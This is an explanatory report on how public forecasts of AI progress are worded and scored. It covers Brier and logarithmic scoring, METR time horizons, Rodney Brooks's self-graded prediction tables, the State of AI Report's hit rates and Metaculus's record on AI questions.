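# Public forecasts of AI progress: published reasoning and track records

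## What makes a forecast about AI checkable, and how forecasts are scored

Forecasts of AI progress are public statements about what AI systems will be able to do, and by when. For decades, most included neither a date nor a probability. Since the late 2010s, researchers, forecasting platforms, companies and commentators have published many that included both, some with long written arguments. Enough of the dates have now passed for readers to build track records, which list everything a person or group predicted, including the misses, next to what happened. How useful a track record is depends first on how the forecaster worded the claims.

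Some claims about AI are too vague to score. In Knowledge at Wharton's interview *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, Tetlock, a psychologist who has tested experts' predictions since the 1980s, quoted Vladimir Putin: "Whoever dominates artificial intelligence this century will dominate the world." Tetlock called this a prediction "that we can monitor", but it is hard to see how anyone could grade it. Putin did not say what counts as dominating AI or the world, and the century has more than seventy years left.

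On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher now at the AI evaluation organisation METR, predicted how long a software task the best AI agent would be able to complete half the time by the end of 2026, measured in the hours a human expert would need. Her middle estimate was 24 hours, with a 20% chance that the figure would be below about 15 hours and a 20% chance that it would be above about 40. She revisited the forecast that March in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026).

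A checkable forecast needs an event, a deadline, a probability, a resolution rule and someone to apply the rule. Cotra's event is a reading on a measure that METR publishes, so people who disagree about AI can still agree on what the reading was. The deadline is the end of the year. Her range serves as the probability, because readers can use it to judge how surprising a result of 12 hours or 60 hours would be. The resolution rule fixes in advance which evidence counts and how to handle awkward cases, such as METR changing its tests. METR produces the number that decides the outcome, and Cotra is on its staff. That connection matters little for a published measurement, but it would matter a lot for a judgment call such as "AI has transformed the economy".

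It is hard to find a judge whom both sides accept. Dan Gardner and Tetlock, in the lead essay of Cato Unbound's *About this Issue* (2011), imagined advocates on both sides of a policy dispute naming in advance the outcomes they expected and the conditions under which they would admit to being wrong. This works only, they added, if partisans who are sure of their case still trust the arbiter. One way to avoid the problem is to use a dataset to settle the question. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025), a standing test of how well AI systems and people forecast, generates some of its questions from templates. For a question such as "Will protests in Niger rise by at least 10% this month?", a program looks up the answer in a conflict database. The answer can still change, because databases are revised and ForecastBench uses the latest value.

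### From political experts to superforecasters

The practice of scoring experts' predictions comes largely from Tetlock. From the mid-1980s to 2003, he collected predictions from about 280 economists, political scientists, intelligence analysts and journalists. In *Expert Political Judgment*, Collins writes that participants rated the likelihood of three possible outcomes by dividing ten points among them. The outcomes might be GDP growth below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, or above 3.25%. Gardner and Tetlock give the total as 28,000 predictions, while WNYC Studios gives more than 82,000, probably because each question produced three ratings.

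The average expert did slightly better than random guessing and slightly worse than a rule that always predicted more of the same. Formal statistical models did best. The experts Tetlock called foxes, who drew on many sources and tended to say "however", forecast better than the rest. The hedgehogs, who applied one big idea everywhere and were readier to call things certain or impossible, did worse than random guessing. Political ideology, qualifications and access to classified information did not explain the difference between the two groups.

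Whether anyone could do much better was an open question until 2011, when IARPA, the research arm of the US intelligence community, began a four-year tournament. Five university teams put probabilities on hundreds of events, most of which resolved within twelve months. A typical question, cited in *Mathematically aggregating experts’ predictions of possible futures*, was whether Turkey would release the imprisoned Kurdish leader Abdullah Ocalan before 1 April 2013. The Good Judgment Project, which Tetlock ran with the psychologist Barbara Mellers, won every year using volunteers. *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting* (Mellers, McCoy and colleagues, 2023) reports that a training module improved accuracy by 6% to 11% a year and that people randomly assigned to teams did better than people working alone. Each year the project also put its most accurate 2% of forecasters,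 the original superforecasters, together in elite teams.

Luck alone does not explain how superforecasters kept their status. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, notes that roughly 70% of them kept it from one year to the next. The project as a whole beat the official control group by 60% in its first year and 78% in its second, and it beat a prediction market of intelligence analysts with access to classified information by 25% or 30%.

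How far this carries over to AI is less clear. IARPA picked questions that would resolve in more than a month but less than a year, and on which a sensible answer lay between 10% and 90%. Kokotajlo thought the winners' habits looked like general truth-finding skills, but conceded that the results are not direct evidence of how predictable advanced AI is. The term "superforecaster" means only that someone has an excellent record on short-range geopolitics.

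### Scoring a probability

The tournament used the Brier score, which the meteorological literature has had since 1950. Take the probability p that the forecaster gave, subtract the outcome o (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), square the difference, and average over all n questions:

Brier score = (1/n) × Σ (p − o)²

Lower is better. The logarithmic score uses only the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened:

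Logarithmic score = −ln(probability given to the actual outcome)

Here are both, for a forecaster who answers three questions:

| Forecast | Outcome | Brier penalty | Logarithmic penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | yes | 0.04 | 0.22 |
| 0.3 | no | 0.09 | 0.36 |
| 0.6 | yes | 0.16 | 0.51 |
| Average | | 0.097 | 0.36 |
| 0.5 every time | | 0.25 | 0.69 |

Older figures can be on a different scale. The tournament used Brier's original version, which adds the squared gaps for "yes" and for "no", so scores on two-way questions are twice as large as under the version above. In Kokotajlo's example, someone who says 80% and is right 80% of the time scores 0.32 on the original scale and 0.16 on the one above.

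The two formulas treat confident mistakes differently. A 99% forecast for an event that doesn't happen gets a Brier penalty of 0.98, close to the maximum of 1, and a 99.9% forecast gets one that is barely higher. The logarithmic penalty rises from 4.6 to 6.9, and it is infinite for a forecaster who claimed certainty. This matters for AI because some of the most important questions concern unlikely events. If such an event happens, a forecaster who gave it 1% and one who gave it 0.01% get almost the same Brier score, although one of them thought it a hundred times more likely. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025), the platform Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score, while Metaculus, the largest public source of AI forecasts in the chapters ahead, uses the logarithmic score and also reports scores relative to other users.

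Both scores are strictly proper, which means that a forecaster gets the lowest expected penalty by stating exactly what she believes, and in no other way. For the Brier score a line of algebra is enough. If she believes the probability is q and reports p, she expects a penalty of

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The term q(1 − q) is the uncertainty she sees in the event itself, and her report can't change it. The other term is zero only when p equals q. So if she believes the probability is 70%, her expected penalty is 0.21 if she reports 70% and 0.30 if she reports 100%.

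Some sensible-looking scores lack this property. *Comparing Sequential Forecasters* (2021) gives the absolute difference between forecast and outcome as an example of an improper score. Under that rule, the same forecaster would expect to lose 0.42 by honestly saying 70% and only 0.30 by claiming to be certain, so exaggerating improves the expected score. Marking forecasts only as right or wrong has a different defect. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) points out that this method can't distinguish between two forecasts on the same side of the threshold, so 51% and 99% get the same score. Commentators who grade their own predictions as hits and misses lose this distinction too.

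Waghmare and Ziegel note that different proper scores can rank the same imperfect forecasters differently, even with unlimited data. Metaculus' *Comparing Forecasting Track Records for AI Benchmarking and Beyond* therefore advises committing to a method before any results come in, because afterwards someone can usually find a method that favours their preferred winner.

### Scoring a quantity or a date

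Many AI forecasts concern a number or a year, and the forecaster's answer is a whole distribution. The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, handles these:

CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1{y ≤ x})² dx

Here y is the actual result, and F(x) is the probability the forecaster gave to a result at or below x. The term 1{y ≤ x} is 0 when x is below the result and 1 otherwise. In effect, the forecaster has answered a yes-or-no question at every possible threshold, such as whether the event will happen by January 2028 or by February 2028, and the integral adds up the Brier penalties for those answers. When the forecast is of a date, the score is in years.

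Suppose one forecaster spreads her probability evenly from the start of 2027 to the start of 2031, and another puts all of his on the start of 2029. If the event happens at the start of 2029, she scores 0.33 years and he scores a perfect 0. If it happens at the start of 2031, she scores 1.33 and he scores 2, the number of years by which he missed.

Most forecasts of very advanced AI have no final CRPS yet because the event they predict hasn't happened. But each month without the event already adds to the penalty for everyone who gave it a real chance of having happened by then. For unresolved questions taken from prediction markets and forecasting platforms, ForecastBench scores forecasts against the crowd's current estimate. Karger and colleagues argue that crowd estimates become more accurate as the resolution date approaches. Until a question resolves, though, a forecaster who correctly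 disagrees with the crowd will score poorly.

### Calibration, baselines, and two kinds of "most likely"

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events occur. The political experts Tetlock studied were poorly calibrated, since only about 70% of the things they called 90% likely happened. Weather forecasters, who get quick and clear feedback, are among the best-calibrated professionals.

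A forecaster can be well calibrated without much insight. If half of all questions resolve "yes", someone who answers 50% to everything is perfectly calibrated, but their answers don't show which events are more likely. Tetlock therefore also measured the ability to give higher probabilities to the things that do happen, which Collins calls discrimination in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*. Calibration also takes many questions to establish. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who makes ten independent predictions at 90% will see three or more of them fail about 7% of the time. Most individual AI forecasters have published records not much longer than ten predictions, often on questions whose outcomes share a common cause.

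A score means little without a baseline, a simple rule that the forecaster should beat. The weakest baseline is answering 50% every time. In politics, "no change" is surprisingly hard to beat because, as Tetlock says, people expect more change in the short term than they get. In AI, "no change" would be easy to beat, and the natural baseline is the trend. When Cotra made her forecast, the best measured model was at about five hours, and the growth rate since 2019 implied somewhat less than 20 hours by December. Her forecast of 24 hours was therefore a modest bet on faster growth, and a fair grader would check whether it was more accurate than the trend line.

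Cotra's range is also lopsided, with the 80th percentile 16 hours above the median and the 20th only 9 hours below it. The median has even odds on either side, while the mode is the single most likely value, and the two differ in a lopsided forecast. A lognormal curve (a bell curve on a logarithmic scale) fitted to Cotra's figures has a mode of about 17 hours. In forecasts of dates, the median and mode can differ by years. Suppose a forecaster gives 20% to 2028, 15% to 2029, 10% to 2030 and 5% to 2031, and spreads the other half thinly over later decades and "never". Her most likely year is 2028, but she reaches even odds only at the end of 2031. Both are honest summaries of her forecast, and a critic who treats one as the other will accuse her of an error she did not make.

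### Benchmarks and the time horizon

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks on which researchers score AI systems. Forecasters like benchmarks because the outcome is a published number. But a benchmark stops being informative once the best models can do nearly all of its tasks.

METR's time horizon is meant to be a longer-lasting scale. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defines the 50% time horizon as the time humans typically take to do tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. METR times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, estimates any missing times, and runs the model on the same tasks. It then fits an S-shaped (logistic) curve for the model's chance of success against human task length, as described in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, and finds the length at which the curve crosses 50%. Reading the curve at 80% gives a shorter,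 stricter horizon.

Time horizons are easy to misread. In a January note on their limitations, METR (2026) stressed that a five-hour horizon does not mean an AI can work alone for five hours, or that people can safely delegate every shorter task to it. Horizons on visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than on software. The estimates also have wide error bars, and for Claude Opus 4.5, the leading model when Cotra made her forecast, the estimate was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours.

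Cotra's January forecast may be hard to grade, however carefully she worded it, if METR cannot precisely measure time horizons as long as those she predicted. Opus 4.6, which followed in February, had an estimated time horizon of about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours that was wider than her entire range for the end of the year. In January METR (2026) enlarged its task set from 170 to 228 tasks, and it regards measurements above 16 hours on that set as unreliable, a limit her median exceeds. By March she thought 24 hours was far too low and guessed more than 100, if anyone could measure it. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported for METR in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure.

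Forecasts about how fast time horizons grow are less sensitive to the method of analysis than forecasts about their level. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* and found that counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, while the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. A question about a level should specify the task set and the success rate, and say that it resolves on the central estimate.

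### The number and the reasoning

A forecaster can publish a number, a rationale (the written reasoning behind it), or both. A reader can later use the number to compute a score, compare that score with a baseline and add it to a track record. A good score on a single forecast could still be luck.

When a forecast includes its rationale, readers can find the step that failed. Cotra wrote that she had extended the long-run trend and then added a little because recent growth might be faster. In February, readers could see that the addition was the part to question. Comparing many rationales can also show which kinds of reasoning go with accuracy. The Good Judgment Project asked trained forecasters to tag their explanations with the principles they had used. Kokotajlo reports that only one principle, comparing the case with a class of similar past cases, was associated with significantly better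 accuracy.

Reasoning without a number is much weaker evidence, because a persuasive argument can be inaccurate. Tetlock found that the confident pundits with powerful stories whom the media sought out were, on average, worse forecasters than the duller ones who kept saying "on the other hand".

A forecast can also score well when its reasoning was wrong. Cotra based her January forecast on a horizon that doubled a little less than twice a year. Suppose growth is much faster, but METR switches to tasks that are harder for models relative to their length, which shortens every measured horizon. The last measurement of 2026 could then be near 24 hours. Her forecast would score well, and only someone who had read her rationale would notice that she had been wrong about the pace.

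## Authors who grade their own predictions: Rodney Brooks and the State of AI Report

On 1 January 2018 Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who once directed the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published three tables of dated predictions on his blog, covering self-driving cars, robotics and AI, and space travel. He promised to grade them every 1 January until 2050, just after his 95th birthday. He complained that pundits were making wild claims about AI at no risk to themselves, and he wanted readers to be able to hold him accountable for his predictions.

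Brooks used three labels and gave no probabilities. "No earlier than" a year means the event will not happen before that year begins, "by" a year means it will happen by the end of that year, and "not in my lifetime" means not before 2050. Some predictions have both a "no earlier than" and a "by" date. To choose the dates, he asked how far a technology had already come. He considered anything not yet shown in a laboratory to be very far off and a prototype to be still a long way off, while something already deployed at scale might spread fairly soon if people wanted it.

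The tables contain 43 predictions with 53 dates between them. Of those dates, 36 are "no earlier than" and six are "not in my lifetime", so about four in five can be wrong only if the event happens earlier than predicted.

### Driverless taxis

Brooks predicted that no major US city would have a driverless taxi service before 2022, even one limited to marked stops, good weather and certain hours. He expected such services in 50 of the 100 biggest cities no earlier than 2028. He predicted that no service would pick people up and drop them off anywhere they chose, even within a restricted area, before 2032.

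In his 2018 post, Brooks did not say whether a car counts as driverless if someone can help it remotely. A year later, he specified that nobody could be operating the car, even remotely. In October 2020, Waymo, Google's self-driving car company, opened a ride service with no driver in the car to the public in a suburb of Phoenix. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2021 January 01*, Brooks (2021) refused to count the service because remote staff oversaw the cars. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2022 January 01*, Brooks (2022) marked his first taxi prediction as correct.

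That May, Brooks took three rides in San Francisco with Cruise, a rival service owned by General Motors, and he called them "truly driverless" in *Predictions Scorecard 2023 January 01* (Brooks, 2023). Then the New York Times reported that Cruise workers intervened every 2.5 to 5 miles. Cruise's chief executive replied that the cars had remote help only 2% to 4% of the time. Brooks (2024) decided that Cruise's service was not driverless and admitted that the company had fooled him. His strictness is reasonable, because driverless taxis were meant to avoid paying people to drive, and a service with staff on call saves less money.

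Brooks (2025) conceded that Waymo's San Francisco service looked and felt like the one he had expected no earlier than 2032. He introduced a new category, "hemming and hawing", rather than marking the prediction wrong. The category covers things that seem to have arrived but in a different form from the one companies had promised. Waymo's service differed in its use of remote staff, and Brooks added that its cars were also less flexible than human drivers about where they stopped.

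In July 2026 Brooks (2026), in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, relaxed the definition for his 50-city prediction. The world had changed, he wrote, so he would now count services with remote operators, provided that no safety driver sat in the front. This cost him nothing. Waymo had been in five cities in 2025, he expected it to reach ten in 2026, and it would then have to quintuple in 2027 to prove him wrong. He did not go back and apply the looser definition to his other taxi predictions:

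| Prediction | Brooks's grade | Grade if remote help is allowed |
|---|---|---|
| First service in a major city, no earlier than 2022 | Correct | Arguable, because of Waymo's 2020 service near Phoenix |
| Pick-up and drop-off anywhere, no earlier than 2032 | Hemming and hawing | Probably wrong by eight years |
| Service in 50 big cities, no earlier than 2028 | Correct, called early | Very likely correct |

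### The next big thing, home robots and a miss

In 2018 the dominant method in AI was deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers on large numbers of examples. Brooks predicted that the generally agreed "next big thing" beyond it would emerge between 2023 and 2027, and that someone had already published papers about it.

By January 2022 Brooks could see a few candidates for the next big thing in AI, including the transformer, the type of neural network behind today's chatbots. He complained that they all derived from deep learning, and said that if nothing else came along he would probably have to give himself a bad grade. Two years later he judged his prediction correct. He said the next big thing was large language models, which are transformers, and that the key paper dated from 2017. He admitted to some luck with the year.

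Both of Brooks's positions are defensible. When a commenter objected in 2018 that deep learning was not going away, Brooks replied that he only meant AI would have a new "poster child". Large language models fit that description very well, but they do not fit "beyond deep learning" as he read those words in 2022. A resolution rule written in 2018 would have had to choose one meaning, and the prediction would have been right under the first and probably wrong under the second.

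The home-robot prediction was easier to grade. In 2018, Brooks predicted that no laboratory would demonstrate a robot able to get around almost any US home, with its steps and clutter, before 2026. He reported in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* that he had found no such demonstration (Brooks, 2026). Amazon's Astro and a robot vacuum from Matic navigated houses impressively, but neither could manage a step. He excluded small four-legged robots because he considered them unsafe around children and useless for anything except scrambling about. His prediction specified only navigation, so someone could dispute the grade by pointing to those robots.

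Brooks wrongly predicted that a spoken assistant that kept track of long-term context and didn't fall into repetitive patterns would be in deployment in 2025. ChatGPT avoided the repetitive patterns, but Brooks judged in January 2026 that language models still needed some form of lasting memory. "I was too optimistic," he wrote. His strict grading had helped his score on taxis but hurt it here, because a grader who accepted stored notes from earlier chats as long-term context might have marked the prediction correct.

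### What a "no earlier than" date can show

By July 2026 Brooks had settled 24 of his "no earlier than" dates. He concedes that one event came early, because venture capitalists had already worked out that adding deep learning to an idea was not enough to make it a good investment. One more, the 2032 taxi service, is listed under "hemming and hawing". He did less well at predicting that something would happen by a deadline, missing three of the nine deadlines he has settled. One of the six he met was "by 2017", which had already passed when he published the table in 2018, and he noted then that the trend was under way.

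Brooks's record is hard to turn into a measure of skill because he didn't give probabilities, which a Brier score requires. If "no earlier than" meant that he was 95% sure, one or two failures in 24 is about what he should have expected. If it meant 70%, he should have had about seven, and his dates were much too cautious. Nobody can tell which he meant.

The format also ignores how long after the given date an event happens. Brooks predicted that electric cars would reach 30% of US car sales no earlier than 2027. In 2025 they were below 8.5%. The prediction is correct, but 2027 would be a poor estimate of when they will reach 30%. Brooks often treats his dates as estimates. He calls some of his correct predictions wildly optimistic. Taken literally, a prediction of "no earlier than 2030" is more likely to be correct when progress is slow, but in July he wrote that his 2030 date for a home-robot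 product was "in real danger" because no laboratory had demonstrated one.

Brooks has also asked whether he deserves credit for predictions about things nobody tried to build. He had given the earliest dates he expected to see freeway lanes reserved for driverless cars and garages where cars park themselves. Neither arrived before its date, but companies had lost interest in both.

Brooks deserves credit for contradicting the confident forecasts of the time. He kept a chart of executives' predictions about self-driving cars, all made by 2017. By January 2026, the dates for 18 of the 20 had passed, and he judged that none had come true. His scepticism about cars did very well by comparison, even if some of his definitions were generous to him.

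### Retiring the tables

Brooks retired the tables in that July 2026 post because, he explained, few of his predictions had dates in the next several years and many technologies had developed in ways nobody expected in 2018. He first graded seven predictions dated 2026 to 2028 early, which left none open before 2030.

Brooks called six of the seven correct. Besides the 50 taxi cities and electric car sales, these covered a city banning human drivers from a large area, regular orbital tourism, a robot that physically helps elderly people with several tasks, and one that carries a package from the van to inside the front door. For the two robots, he argued that at least eight of the ten years had passed with no real visible progress. He missed the seventh, which was that tourist flights to the edge of space would take place more than once a week by 2026. One of the two companies in the business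 had stopped flying in 2024 to build new craft, and the other announced a two-year pause in January.

These calls are probably right. But a claim that something will happen no earlier than 2028 can still turn out wrong until the end of 2027, so an author who grades their own claim in July 2026 is relying on a second forecast instead of the outcome.

Brooks will continue his January reviews and mention the remaining dated predictions as they come due. He will also follow five new predictions, which run to 2036 and will be harder to grade. One is that the dexterity of deployed robots will remain "pathetic" compared with human hands.

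### The State of AI Report

The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of the field from the venture capital firm Air Street Capital, mostly predicts that things will happen soon, whereas Brooks mostly predicts that they will not. Each edition ends with about ten predictions for the next twelve months. A year later, the report marks each one as a hit, a partial or a miss and briefly explains why, without editing the original wording. In 2024, for example, it predicted that an open-source model would surpass OpenAI's o1 on a range of reasoning benchmarks. DeepSeek-R1 did so three months later.

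Of 69 graded predictions made from 2018 to 2025, 33 were hits, 13 were partials and 23 were misses. That is a hit rate of 48%, or 57% with half credit for partials. In July 2026, when 59 predictions had been graded, the audit page gave a rate of 59% with half credit, while the State of AI Report's scorecard page showed "66% with partial credit" for the same predictions. Counting every partial as a full hit gives the higher figure.

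A partial is a prediction that got the direction right but failed a specific condition, such as the size of a deal or the company involved. A strict resolution rule would count it as wrong. Five of the ten predictions from 2025 received this grade, compared with eight of the 59 before them. Brooks's "hemming and hawing" similarly spares him a miss when an event he ruled out seems to have happened.

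A hit rate means little unless readers know how hard the predictions were. Someone who bet against each of the 69 predictions coming fully true would have been right 36 times, or 52%, slightly better than the report's own rate. The report argues that a coin flip is the wrong comparison because most of its predictions were about unlikely events, such as a particular acquisition collapsing. That is fair if the events really were unlikely. Getting 33 right is excellent if the predictions had a 20% chance on average, which would give about 14 hits, but disappointing if the average was 60%, which would give about 41. The report gives no probabilities, so readers cannot check how likely the events were. Readers can now vote on the open predictions, and if those votes come in early enough, they could serve as an independent estimate of difficulty.

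The State of AI Report also concludes that its authors are better at predicting technology and its builders than at predicting dealmakers and governments. The evidence is thin, because geopolitics and investment both scored 38% on only four predictions each, and policy scored 67%, slightly above research at 63%.

Air Street Capital has an interest in the results, because a reputation for foresight helps an investor. The published grades don't show obvious favouritism. Predictions about investment have some of the worst grades, and the authors say their worst recent miss was predicting that funding for humanoid robots would trail off. But they have not applied the one-year deadline evenly. They marked a 2018 prediction about chips and the US-China trade war as a miss because it came true too late. Yet one of their hits is a 2020 prediction that Nvidia would not end up completing its purchase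 of Arm, a chip designer. That prediction had no stated deadline, and they justify the grade by citing the deal's collapse in February 2022, more than a year later.

### What an outside grader would add

Unlike most commentary about AI, Brooks's archive gives readers something to check. They can compare his 2022 warning about a bad grade with his 2024 claim of victory and decide which to believe. They can also find mistakes. Brooks has written that he never changed the prediction columns of his tables, but his first taxi prediction reads "no earlier than 2022" in the original and in the January 2021 copy, and "no earlier than 2021" in every copy since January 2022. This looks like a copying error, and by his definition of driverless the prediction is correct with either year. A second person checking the tables would probably have caught it.

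In 2022, Brooks asked whether he could be unbiased after 45 years in the field and answered, "Probably not." His grades still reach people who will never read the tables. The Los Angeles Times column *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* (2024) focused on his sixth scorecard and presented him as the person to put the technology industry's promises in perspective.

An outside grader would have defined "driverless" before the first disputed ride, applied that definition to every taxi prediction, and waited for the deadlines. In a forum thread about Brooks's *Predictions Scorecard, 2025 January 01* (2025), an anonymous commenter complained that probably nothing Waymo did could meet his standard, and another suggested moving such predictions to a third-party platform such as Metaculus. Self-grading remains common, and the AI 2027 team also grades its own scenario, although outsiders now keep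 lists of what company leaders have promised. Brooks and the State of AI Report did not give probabilities for their predictions, and an outside grader could not supply them afterward.

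## Metaculus: a public platform's record on AI questions

The physicist Anthony Aguirre and the astrophysicist Greg Laughlin started Metaculus, a site where thousands of volunteers put probabilities on future events. Brooks grades his own forecasts, but on Metaculus the staff decide the outcomes, under rules that everyone can read in advance. The staff still have to deal with arguments about wording.

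### The life of a question

In early 2026, Metaculus posed the question "Will Anthropic be a designated supply chain risk on May 1, 2026?" Any registered user can propose a question like this, although staff write many of them. Moderators pick the best proposals and edit them. Metaculus compares the resolution criteria to a legal contract, and they override the accompanying background text, so small choices of wording matter. The Anthropic question concerns the company's status on a single day, so if the government had made the designation in March and withdrawn it in April, the answer would presumably have been "no".

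While a question is open, forecasters can enter, change or withdraw a probability, or a probability distribution if the answer is a number or a date. They discuss evidence and wording in the comments. Metaculus hides the combined forecast at first so that the earliest entries don't anchor later ones. If a commenter spots an ambiguity early, staff can clarify the question's rule with little harm, but a late clarification can hurt forecasters who had reasonably read the rule another way.

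Only administrators can resolve a question. Besides "yes" and "no", they can rule it ambiguous if the facts are unclear, or annul it if the rules didn't cover what happened. Ambiguous and annulled questions don't count towards anyone's score. The Anthropic question resolved "yes". Metaculus annulled 30 of the 327 questions in the same contest, about 9%. For the few questions it considers most important, Metaculus names a person or panel in advance to rule on them.

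### Combining and comparing forecasts

For a yes-or-no question, the "Community Prediction" is the median of users' current forecasts, with more weight on recent ones. If Alex says 80%, Bailey 60% and Cedar 20%, all at about the same time, the median is 60%, and it would still be 60% if Cedar said 1%. For numbers and dates, Metaculus averages users' probability curves. Until November 2024 it also calculated a "Metaculus Prediction", which gave more weight to people with better records and then pushed the result towards the extremes to compensate for common biases. On questions that resolved in 2021, the gain was tiny, with a Brier score (lower is better) of 0.107 for the weighted forecast and 0.108 for the community forecast.

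To compare people on the same question, Metaculus uses the peer score, which Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* explains:

Peer score = 100 × average of (ln p − ln p′)

Here p is the probability a forecaster gave to what actually happened, p′ is the probability another forecaster gave to it, and the average runs over all the others. For the three forecasters above, the scores are:

| Forecaster | Probability of "yes" | Peer score if "yes" | Peer score if "no" |
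|---|---|---|---|
| Alex | 80% | +83.7 | −104.0 |
| Bailey | 60% | +40.5 | 0 |
| Cedar | 20% | −124.2 | +104.0 |

Peer scores on each question add up to zero. A correct forecast on an easy question scores very little, because everyone else was right too. The State of AI Report's hit rate has no such adjustment for difficulty. But a peer score also depends on who else is forecasting, so the same forecasts would score lower against experts than against beginners. The Community Prediction's average peer score is 14.8, and Metaculus reports that it has ranked in the site's top ten over every two-year period since 2016.

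### The 2023 analysis of AI questions

In March 2023 an analysis of some of the platform's AI questions gave the Community Prediction a Brier score of 0.237, which critics described as near chance. In May, Metaculus (2023) replied with *Exploring Metaculus's AI Track Record*, which covered all 152 AI questions resolved by then. Just over 2,000 people had forecast on the yes-or-no questions and about 1,100 on the rest. Lower scores are better:

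| | 64 yes-or-no questions (Brier) | 88 questions on dates and quantities (CRPS) |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted Metaculus Prediction | 0.182 | 0.103 |
| Community Prediction | 0.207 | 0.096 |
| Uninformed guess | 0.25 | 0.172 |

The uninformed guess was 50% for yes-or-no questions and an even spread over the allowed range for questions about dates and quantities. The Community Prediction's penalty was 17% lower than the guess's on yes-or-no questions and 44% lower on dates and quantities. The second result is very unlikely to be luck, because Metaculus resampled the questions and found less than a 0.1% chance that the Community Prediction would do as badly as the even spread. But an even spread is easy to beat if the question writer has allowed a wide range. Metaculus did not test the Community Prediction against a trend line, which is the more natural baseline for AI.

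Metaculus also argued that 0.207 is a respectable score on hard questions. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster expects a worse score on any event whose probability is between about 30% and 70%. In a simulation that assumed the crowd's probabilities were exactly right, the crowd scored worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time. The 64 questions were therefore too few to show that the crowd was badly calibrated or, as Metaculus conceded, that it was well calibrated. Staff found that the crowd had been overconfident on the date and quantity questions where it scored worst, and that the push towards the extremes had increased its overconfidence.

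The questions covered AI capabilities, laboratory funding, export bans and legislation, so a decent average doesn't guarantee good forecasts on any one of these topics. Metaculus also evaluated its own record, although outsiders can retrieve the underlying forecasts and check the evaluation.

### Where forecasters were surprised

In 2019, the grant-maker Open Philanthropy commissioned Metaculus to run a prize tournament of 111 questions about AI progress (Open Philanthropy, 2023). By June 2023, 69 had clear answers. Taken together, the forecasts on these questions showed no bias towards fast or slow progress, because errors in opposite directions cancelled out. Forecasters underestimated benchmark scores, but overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers, and perhaps slightly overestimated economic measures such as the market value of technology companies.

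The analyst who scored the forecasts, whose conclusions were personal and not Open Philanthropy's, was wary of concluding from the results that AI was improving faster than expected while its effect on the world lagged behind. The computing questions included one on the total power of the world's 500 largest supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations, and paper counts over six months may depend on conference deadlines.

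When forecasters were too optimistic, they were usually far too optimistic. The true value fell below their 10th percentile more often than between their 10th and 50th, though the second range should have contained four times as many results. About 70% of the forecasts scored better than spreading probability evenly across the possible answers would have. The average logarithmic score was 0.70 (higher is better), against 2.17 for all such questions on the site. That comparison is a little harsh on these forecasts, because the AI questions closed unusually long before their answers were known.

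Forecasts were no less accurate on questions that resolved about two years after closing than on those that resolved in less than a year. Some of the tournament's questions looked more than six years ahead, but none of those could have resolved by 2023. The result therefore gives little support to forecasts about the 2030s.

Most of the 69 answers also came in before or just after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Metaculus does not seem to have published a comparable review of its AI questions since, and its research has turned mainly to whether AI systems can forecast. The scores above therefore measure how a smaller crowd did in an earlier period.

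### General AI and a model Ferrari

One of the site's most popular AI questions has no answer yet. Barnett (2020), in *When will the first general AI system be devised*, set the closing date at the end of 2199. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy on a prediction market, reproduces the criteria. A single AI system must be able to:

- pass a two-hour Turing test, in which judges use text, images and audio to try to tell it apart from humans;
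- control a robot that assembles a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4, or something equivalent, from written instructions;
- answer at least 75% of questions correctly in every subject of a broad exam for AI systems, and 90% on average;
- solve at least 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt.

The system has to be integrated enough to explain its exam answers, for example, or to report on its progress with the car, so a bundle of specialised programs doesn't qualify.

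By summer 2026 AI systems were solving important open problems in mathematics, but that does not count towards the robotics test, which requires assembling a model Ferrari. A system that could do every desk job in the world would not qualify if it could not control the robot. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, points out that the definition is also too loose, because an AI could pass all four tests and still be unable to do most remote jobs. A second Metaculus question, about the first "weakly general" AI, has easier tests and does not require a robot. In October 2025 its median forecast was August 2027, six years earlier than the median for Barnett's version.

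The question can resolve through a demonstration, a "confident credible statement" from the developers that their system could pass the tests, or a majority vote of Barnett and two experts he chooses. A company with no interest in running the model car test could therefore bring the date forward by years by announcing that its system could pass, if the administrators believed it.

The crowd's median has moved a great deal:

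| When | Median date for the first general AI system |
|---|---|
| August 2020 | 2032 |
| October 2021 | 2047 |
| April 2022 | 2036 |
| Early 2025 | April 2030 |
| October 2025 | October 2033 |
| February 2026 | 2033 |
| Early December 2026 | April 2030 |

The latest median on Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* is 15 April 2030, based on about 1,900 forecasters. After six years of rapid progress, it is only two years earlier than the first median. 80,000 Hours writes that the median was 50 years away in 2020, which doesn't fit the early readings. It labels its own chart as showing the mean, which may explain the difference, because a few forecasts in the 22nd century can pull a mean decades beyond the median.

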